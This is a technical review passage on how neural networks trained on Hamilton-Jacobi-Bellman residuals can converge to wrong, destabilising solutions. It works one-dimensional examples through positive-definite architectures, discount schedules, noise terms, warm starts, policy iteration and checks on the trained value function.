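You and colleagues built these properties into a network. It takes the difference between the state and the target as its input, passes it through several layers and squares the result:

h₁ = x − x_target, hₖ₊₁ = σ(θₖhₖ), V(x) = hᵀh + ε‖x − x_target‖².

Here θₖ is the weight matrix of layer k, σ is the activation function, h in the last formula is the output of the last layer, and ε is a small constant such as 0.001.

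- The layers have no bias terms, and σ(0) = 0. At the target, every layer therefore outputs zero, so V is zero there.
- The squared output hᵀh cannot be negative.
- The last term makes V positive even at states where the layers happen to output zero. It also makes V grow without limit far from the target.

The general idea is older. Tassa and Erez cite a 1993 paper in which C. J. Goh wrote the value function as a sum of squares, for problems with quadratic costs and a system that can rest at the origin.

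The activation function restricts what the network can represent. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling the distance to the target always quadruples V. This suits linear-quadratic problems but few others. With tanh, V always has the same value at opposite points on either side of the target. You et al. mention both functions as suitable, but their cart-pole and drone experiments used ELU, which imposes neither restriction.

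V also has zero slope at the target, so with a quadratic cost on the input, the greedy input there is zero. The system must therefore be able to rest at the target without input. A drone needs thrust to hover, so the engineer has to measure the input relative to the hovering thrust. The paper by You and colleagues gives the drone's running cost as ‖x‖² + ‖u‖², where u is the thrust of the two propellers. If this formula is taken literally, hovering would add about 48 to the total cost per unit of time forever, and the theorem would not apply.

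An earlier design, the Lagrangian network, also gives V the right sign. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time*, used it for rewards. For costs, it reads

V(x) = (x − x_target)ᵀ L(x)L(x)ᵀ (x − x_target),

where a network outputs L(x), a lower triangular matrix with a positive diagonal. V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and flat at the target. But it can have other valleys, as Lutter and colleagues point out, and a greedy policy might steer into one of them.

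You and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why their own network performed better. Their network can have the same defect, though. With two tanh units in the first layer and one in the second, it can represent

V(x) = tanh²(tanh 2x − tanh x) + 0.001x².

This function is 0.085 at x = 0.5 and 0.005 at x = 2, and it has a false valley near x = 2. Neither architecture rules out false valleys by itself. The HJB equation rules them out because the slope is zero at the bottom of a smooth valley, so the residual there equals the cost of staying without input. In the one-dimensional problem, that cost is about 4 at x = 2.

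### Positivity does not guarantee that training succeeds

You et al. prove that if training reaches an exact solution of the undiscounted equation, that solution is stabilising. Their theorem does not cover whether training reaches one, so it does not fully support their claim that the architecture "guarantees convergence to the stable solution by construction".

The one-dimensional problem again allows a check by hand. A positive-definite model with a single weight w is V(x) = (w² + 0.001)x², so p = w² + 0.001 can never be negative. For residual descent, the dividing point is still p = 1:

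| Start w | Start p | Residual descent ends at | Semi-gradient update ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.251 | p = 2.414 | p = 2.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.251 | p = 0.001 | p = 2.414 |

From w = 0.5, residual descent shrinks w towards zero because w can no longer reach −0.414. Descent stops with almost no control, so the state grows nearly as fast as it would with none. The residual is then about x², so an engineer would notice the failure. In this example, requiring positivity replaces a wrong solution that has zero residual with a local minimum that has a large residual.

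In this example, positivity is enough to make the semi-gradient update reach the stabilising solution from every nonzero w, because it excludes the starts below −0.414 from which p would diverge to minus infinity. You et al. trained their network only by gradient descent on a residual loss, so their experiments do not test positivity with the semi-gradient update.

In the cart-pole and drone experiments, they divided the residual by the running cost before averaging its absolute value. This can help. In the one-dimensional problem, it lowers the dividing point from 1 to 0.414 if the gradient includes the effect of the weights on the greedy input, but has no effect on the dividing point if training treats the input as fixed.

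The initial weights may explain why training nevertheless succeeded in all their reported comparisons. They used layers of 128, 128 and 64 units and LeCun initialisation, which draws each weight with a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer. Averaged over such weights, the initial V near the target is about 64/n times the squared distance, where n is the number of state variables. For the two-dimensional linear example, this coefficient is about 32, which is far above the dividing point of 1 and makes V much steeper than a plain network would be at the start of training.

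The architecture may therefore help as much by starting on the correct side as by excluding wrong solutions. Training the same network with much smaller initial weights would separate the two effects.

### When a small residual is enough

Training never reaches a residual of exactly zero, so the Lyapunov argument has to allow for some error. With a residual δ(x), V falls at the rate c(x) − δ(x) instead of the running cost c(x). If δ(x) is smaller than c(x) at every state except the target, V still falls at all of those states.

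Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, turns this into a guarantee for undiscounted problems. Let Q(x) be the part of the running cost that depends on the state. Suppose that V is smooth enough, zero at the target and positive near it, and that

|δ(x)| ≤ εQ(x), with ε below 1,

throughout a level set of V that lies inside the training region. (This ε is unrelated to the constant in the network.) Then V differs from the value function by at most a fraction ε, and the greedy policy costs at most 2ε/(1 − ε) more than the optimum, as a fraction of the optimal cost. For ε = 0.1, the value is within 10 percent and the extra cost is at most 22 percent.

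The guarantee requires both conditions. For V = px², p = 2.4 and p = −0.4 give the same residual, so positivity is needed to rule out p = −0.4. The value p = 0.001 is positive but fails the residual condition because its residual exceeds x².

A small average residual is weaker evidence. A mean squared residual of 10⁻⁴ allows a typical residual of 0.01, which equals the state cost x² at a distance of 0.1 from the target. Closer to the target, the equation could fail completely without raising the average much. Liu shows that even keeping the residual small at every state is not enough. For the related equation for the cost of a fixed policy, a residual can stay below any chosen positive number while its sum along each trajectory is infinite. Dividing by the running cost, as You and colleagues did, brings the loss closer to Liu's condition. But they averaged the loss over sampled states, and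 the guarantee requires the condition to hold at every state.

Liu checked the condition for an inverted pendulum on the square from −1 to 1 in angle and angular velocity. The network had one layer of 400 units, and its design did not guarantee positive values. Subtracting the network's value and linear term at the target made its value and slope exactly zero there. A program for proving bounds on neural networks then confirmed the condition with ε = 0.00022 in about two minutes. Near the target, where the residual and the cost both vanish, the program checked bounds on second derivatives instead. With 800 units, ε fell to 0.00014, but the check took about 11 minutes. Liu notes that such checks remain difficult in higher dimensions.

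Restricting to a level set can exclude much of the training region. For the mass on a line with cost 4x₁² + 5x₂² + u², the largest level set that fits inside the square from −2 to 2 covers just under half of the square. From the corner (2, 2), the mass leaves the square immediately, even under the optimal policy.

### Tasks without a resting state

The positive-definite network needs a known target state where the system can rest at zero cost. Walking has no such state, because its goal is a repeating cycle of movements. You et al. name this as the main limitation of their architecture. For such tasks, they suggest better initialisation or methods that optimise the policy directly, without solving the Bellman equation.

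Tassa and Erez also mention simulated swimmers that Rémi Coulom trained with a cost linear in velocity. The swimmers' controllers produce a repeating swimming motion instead of bringing the body to rest. A network that forces V to be lowest at one chosen resting state would impose the wrong goal on such a task.

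## Steering training towards the stabilising solution

Several methods keep an ordinary network but control where training starts and how it proceeds. In the one-dimensional problem with dx/dt = x + u and cost x² + u², residual descent with small steps reaches the stabilising solution from any initial p above 1. These are exactly the starts whose greedy policy, u = −px, already stabilises the system. Much of the work in these methods is therefore finding a stabilising start.

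### Relaxing the discount during training

An engineer can first train with discounting strong enough to make the problem easy, then weaken it in stages, starting each stage from the weights learned in the previous one. Tassa and Erez proposed such a schedule in 2007, and Lutter and colleagues used another version in 2019.

Neither paper calculates which starts lead to which solution, but the one-dimensional problem makes this easy. Let a = 1 − 1/(2τ). The discounted equation is then 1 + 2ap − p² = 0, its roots are a ± √(a² + 1), and the dividing point for residual descent is p = a. The table follows a schedule that begins at p = 0:

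| Discount time constant τ | Start of the stage | Dividing point | Upper root, where the stage ends | Lower root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −1 | 0.41 | −2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| infinite | 1.62 | 1 | 2.41 | −0.41 |

Every stage starts above its dividing point, so training ends at 2.41. Without the schedule, residual descent from p = 0 would have ended at −0.41.

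The stages must not be too far apart. If τ jumps from 0.25 to 1, training starts at 0.41, which is below the new dividing point of 0.5, and residual descent goes to −0.62. Removing the discount then takes it to −0.41. Since discounting acts like extra damping, a jump succeeds only if the current policy also stabilises the less damped system of the next stage. Tassa and Erez similarly call each stage's controller "scaffolding" for the next. The last jump, to no discounting, works only from a τ above 0.5, because for τ up to 0.5 even the optimal discounted policy does not stabilise the system.

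Lutter and colleagues explain the method in terms of its starting point. As τ shrinks towards zero, the desired solution approaches zero and the undesired one goes to minus infinity. At τ = 0.01 the two roots are 0.01 and −98, so a network that starts near zero is close only to the desired one. Faster systems need stronger discounting, and so a smaller τ, at the start. For dx/dt = 10x + u, p = 0 is on the correct side only if τ is below 0.05.

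Tassa and Erez held τ constant at first, raised it along an S-shaped curve, and then held it constant again. They found that the speed of the increase did not matter as long as the network could adapt to it. Lutter and colleagues weakened the discount whenever the error fell below a threshold or a set number of epochs had passed, a rule they describe as a heuristic. The epoch limit is risky because the discount can change before the network has moved past the next dividing point.

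The schedule always led to the stabilising solution in Tassa and Erez's linear problem. Lutter and colleagues used their schedule to train a controller to swing up a pendulum with limited torque. The controller succeeded from all 300 random starts, at costs close to those of a method that optimises each trajectory separately. They did not train the same network without the schedule, so the result doesn't show that the schedule was necessary.

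Tassa and Erez note that if the running cost jumps, for example at the edge of a target region, the value function for small τ is almost as discontinuous as the cost and harder to learn than the final one, so they did not use the schedule for the car on the hill. You et al. cite them for a broader objection, that strong discounting complicates the optimisation and makes the problem nearly ill-defined. But the costs in You et al.'s cart-pole and drone tasks are smooth, so Tassa and Erez's reason does not apply there.

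Strong discounting can still slow training. In the one-dimensional problem, the loss ½(1 + 2ap − p²)² has curvature 4(a² + 1) at either root. This is about 9,600 at τ = 0.01 but 8 without discounting, so gradient descent has to start with steps about 1,200 times smaller. Tassa and Erez's formulation avoids this by dividing the value by τ, which reduces the curvature at τ = 0.01 to about 1.

The comparison by You and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the discount schedule, because the method they compared against also used a Lagrangian network. They only hypothesise that these two features explain its higher costs. A schedule also relies on the desired solution changing gradually. Lutter and colleagues note that the undiscounted value function may be discontinuous, and a smooth network can then fail to follow it.

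### Adding noise to the equation

Tassa and Erez also help training by treating the motion as slightly noisy. With one state variable and noise of variance σ² per unit of time, the right-hand side of the HJB equation gains the term ½σ²V″, where V″ is the second derivative of V. The training program evaluates this term without simulating any noise.

The term removes solutions with false valleys at kinks. For the point that moves between two exits at 0 and 1, with ε for ½σ², the equation becomes

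0 = 1 − |V′| + εV″.

Wherever the slope is zero, V″ must equal −1/ε, so V can have a peak but no valley. This introduces a small error in the value. For small ε, the value in the middle is 0.5 − ε, so ε = 0.05 gives 0.45 instead of 0.5 and rounds off the peak over a distance of about 0.05.

A kink often marks the place where the best input switches from one extreme to the other. Tassa and Erez warn that smoothing it can make the policy suboptimal or even make it miss its goal, so they shrink the smoothing term during training. But without the term, functions with false valleys again satisfy the equation almost everywhere, so the method relies on the network being close to the right function by then. They shrink the term only after relaxing the discount, because they link divergence to the growing weight of future costs.

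Noise does not remove smooth undesired solutions such as −0.414x². A quadratic has a constant second derivative, so noise only shifts it up or down. With discounting, px² + τσ²p satisfies the noisy equation for both roots p. An unstable system with kinks in its value function may therefore need both aids.

### Starting from a solver's data

A warm start uses another method to bring the network close to the right function before residual descent begins. Borovykh, Kalise and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven initialization of deep learning solvers for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*, do this in two steps:

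1. They write the dynamics without input as A(x)x, with a matrix that depends on the state. At each sampled state they treat this matrix as constant and solve the Riccati equation for its stabilising solution P(x). They then fit the network to the resulting values and slopes.
2. They discard these data and train the same network on the HJB residual alone.

The data are only approximate for nonlinear systems, because the slope P(x)x leaves out how P changes with the state. The second step is meant to correct this error. Borovykh and colleagues decided against minimising both losses together because, in a nonlinear problem, the two losses train the network towards different functions.

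They tested the method on a two-dimensional linear problem and on a nonlinear one, a mass on a line with an additional force proportional to the cube of its position. In the linear problem, A, B and Q are identity matrices and R is 0.2 times the identity. With their factor of ½ in the value function, the roots are 0.69 and −0.29 in each coordinate and the dividing point is 0.2. A network that starts near zero is on the wrong side, and training on the residual alone did lead to a wrong solution. The table gives the mean squared error of the value function, as the median of ten runs:

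| Data points | Linear, data only | Linear, both steps | Nonlinear, data only | Nonlinear, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.044 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.046 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.014 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0081 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Borovykh and colleagues write that pre-training ensures convergence to the correct solution, but the table supports this only when there are enough data. With ten points in the nonlinear problem, the network was fairly accurate after pre-training, but training on the residual then made it about 16 times worse. Twenty points were enough to prevent this. An engineer who uses pre-training should therefore check that the error against the solver's data does not jump during residual training.

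They also applied the method to five interacting agents, a system with ten state variables. Training on the residual alone did not produce the correct control. Training first on 500 data points and then on the residual produced a smooth, stabilising controller, while training on the data alone produced a rougher one.

Fitting the network to a steep quadratic, such as 3‖x‖², would be a simpler warm start because it needs no solver, but it does not always give a stabilising policy. It does in the one-dimensional problem, where any coefficient p above 1 works. For a mass on a line with R = 1, however, the greedy policy of c(x₁² + x₂²) is u = −cx₂, which slows the mass down but never returns it to the target.

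*Initialization-driven neural generation and training for high-dimensional optimal control* (2025) reverses the order for problems with a fixed end time. It first trains a network roughly on the residual and uses that network to supply initial guesses to a solver for single trajectories. It then trains the final network on the solver's results.

### Policy iteration and its first policy

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, which avoids solving the full HJB equation at once. For a fixed policy, the equation contains no minimisation and is linear in V, so each step is easier.

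In the one-dimensional problem, let the policy be u = −kx with gain k. Its cost px² must satisfy (1 + k²) + 2p(1 − k) = 0, so

p = (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)),

and the next gain is k = p. Two starts lead to different solutions:

| First gain k | p after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.417 | 2.414 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.417 | −0.414 |

The second sequence goes wrong in its first round. With k = 0 no control is applied, so the state grows and the true cost is infinite, but the linear equation still has the finite solution −0.5x². If a program solves the equation without simulating the policy, the negative sign is the only indication of the error.

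Newton's method gives the same formula for p when applied to the equation 1 + 2p − p² = 0, which explains both the speed of convergence and the dependence on the starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this connection for Riccati equations to David Kleinman's 1968 work. The survey also notes that policy iteration typically needs 5 to 10 rounds in finite problems, whatever the discount factor γ. Value iteration can need hundreds when γ is close to one.

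*Robustness of Online Identification-based Policy Iteration to Noisy Data* (2025) states a theorem that, for discrete-time linear-quadratic problems, if the first gain stabilises the system, every later gain does too, the cost never rises, and the gains converge to the optimal one. But policy iteration does not provide that first gain, which is why *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy* (2026) calls Kleinman's iteration "not self-starting". That paper proposes a finite-horizon calculation to start it. In the one-dimensional problem, a short horizon is enough, because the optimal first input for a horizon of T time units, with no cost at the end, has a gain above 1 once T exceeds 0.62.

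Another option is to make the system artificially stable and gradually restore the real one, as *Stabilizer Design for Policy Iteration in Stochastic Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) describes. If the artificial system has uniform extra damping, this is equivalent to a discount schedule. Meng, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees*, use discounting directly and give a condition under which policy iteration can start from a policy that does not stabilise the system. In the one-dimensional problem with τ = 0.25, policy iteration from k = 0 gives gains of 0.5, 0.417 and 0.414, approaching the correct discounted solution. The discount must still be relaxed, because a gain of 0.414 does not stabilise the system.

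For nonlinear systems, Ehring, Azmi and Haasdonk (2025), in *On the Convergence of the Policy Iteration for Infinite-Horizon Nonlinear Optimal Control*, require a stabilising first policy and a region that the system never leaves under the current policy. If a smooth policy stabilises the system within such a region, and does so exponentially fast near the target, the linear equation for its cost has only one smooth solution that is zero at the target. This is because the difference between any two such solutions stays constant along every trajectory, and every trajectory converges to the target, where both are zero.

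The improved policy may take the state out of the old region, so Ehring and colleagues construct a new region inside the old one after each round. The next greedy policy is undefined unless the current policy's cost function has a gradient. Ehring and colleagues also point out that the early convergence proofs assumed this gradient exists for every policy, but several later papers cited those proofs as if they had proved it.

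### Policy iteration with neural networks

Network versions of policy iteration train a network in each round on the residual of the linear equation for a fixed policy. Yang, Gim and Kim (2025), in *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration*, prove that the exact iteration converges exponentially fast for two-player games. The first policies need only be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the inputs change at a limited rate as the state changes. They need not be stabilising, because the game ends at a fixed time with a known final cost, which fixes the leftover term. The proof also assumes bounded costs, dynamics and inputs, and noise in every direction. An undiscounted stabilisation task has no end time and usually no such noise.

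*Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies problems without an end time, assuming noise in every direction, limited inputs, and discounting strong enough to outweigh the fastest possible growth in cost. Under these assumptions, every policy, whether or not it stabilises the system, has exactly one cost function among functions of limited growth.

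The discounting assumption is restrictive for unstable systems. In the one-dimensional problem without input, x² grows like e^(2t), so 1/τ must exceed 2, which means τ < 0.5. The optimal discounted policy fails to stabilise the system in exactly this range, so the theorem removes the need for a stabilising first policy only where the final policy does not stabilise the system either.

When training is limited to a bounded region, even the linear equation has extra solutions unless the boundary values are known. Kim and colleagues prove that the influence of the missing values decays exponentially with distance from the edge, so training on a wider region than the controller needs can make up for them. Their final error bound assumes that exact policy iteration converges and that errors in one round do not grow too much in the next. It covers only a limited number of rounds, because each round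 uses up part of the extra width.

In a comparison using the same network and number of training steps, network policy iteration and direct training on the full HJB residual were equally accurate on linear problems with two state variables. Direct training failed on one of three seeds with five state variables and on all three with ten. With ten, its value error was 28 times that of policy iteration, although its residual was only 1.2 to 1.7 times as large.

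This is good evidence that holding the policy fixed makes training more reliable, but not that it protects against a bad start. Kim and colleagues chose linear systems that return to the target without control, so their first policy, which applied no input, was already stabilising. For the same reason, a network that starts near zero is on the correct side of the dividing point in the one-dimensional analogy. Their direct runs therefore probably failed for another reason, such as the missing boundary values or the difficulty of fitting ten dimensions. Even policy iteration had a relative error of 31 percent in ten dimensions, which fell below 1 percent with more training steps and a smaller region.

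*Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) uses a similar method with random policies, in which better inputs are more likely.

### Optimising the policy directly

For walking, You and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods instead. These methods adjust the policy to lower its measured cost, so there is no need to distinguish between Bellman solutions.

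In the one-dimensional problem, starting from x = 1, the policy of the undesired solution costs 6.59 over one time unit, no control costs 3.19, and a gain of 1 costs 2. The undesired policy therefore has the highest measured cost of the three, and the cost falls as the gain k increases from 0. The best constant gain stabilises the system only if the horizon is longer than one time unit. At exactly one time unit, the best gain is 1, which only holds the state where it is.

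An engineer who uses a policy-gradient method gives up several benefits of a value function. You et al. mention that value-based methods can learn efficiently from stored data, whereas a basic policy-gradient method needs new trajectories whenever the policy changes. The basic method also yields no function that predicts the cost from each state or serves as a Lyapunov function. Many practical versions estimate the policy's cost with a trained value function, and errors in that function can again distort the policy.

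### Checking a trained value function

Whichever method an engineer uses, a few inexpensive checks can expose an undesired solution that the residual does not reveal.

The greedy policy should be simulated from many states, for long enough to reveal slow divergence. For example, under the greedy policy for the solution −0.414x², a state starting at 0.01 takes about 3.7 time units to reach 2. Kim and colleagues found that a controller can enter regions that the training points hardly cover, and they recommend adding points along its simulated trajectories. They also use simulations to decide when to stop training.

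One way to check a learned value function V is to compare the cost it predicts with the cost accumulated in simulation. The predicted cost is V at the start minus V at the target, and the simulation must continue until the state has settled at the target. Over a shorter run, the accumulated cost equals the fall in V for every exact Bellman solution, so agreement doesn't show that V is the stabilising one. Lutter and colleagues made the full comparison for their linear system, and the predicted and accumulated costs matched. They also compared the costs with those of separately optimised trajectories, which can reveal a policy that stabilises the system but wastes effort.

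If running costs are never negative, no state should have a lower V than the target, and the engineer can test this at sampled states. In controllable and observable linear-quadratic problems, the test rejects every undesired quadratic solution, provided that the samples include a state where that solution is negative. A function with local minima away from the target can still pass, so the engineer should also search for other points where the slope is zero.

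**Retraining from several starts** can reveal a wrong solution. If two runs reach a small residual but different functions, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different seeds of one initialisation scheme may all start on the same side of the dividing point. In the one-dimensional problem, residual descent would lead practically every start drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to −0.414. The starts should therefore differ in initial curvature as well as random seed. One way is to vary the initialisation scheme, as You and colleagues did, for example by drawing weights uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 or from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.
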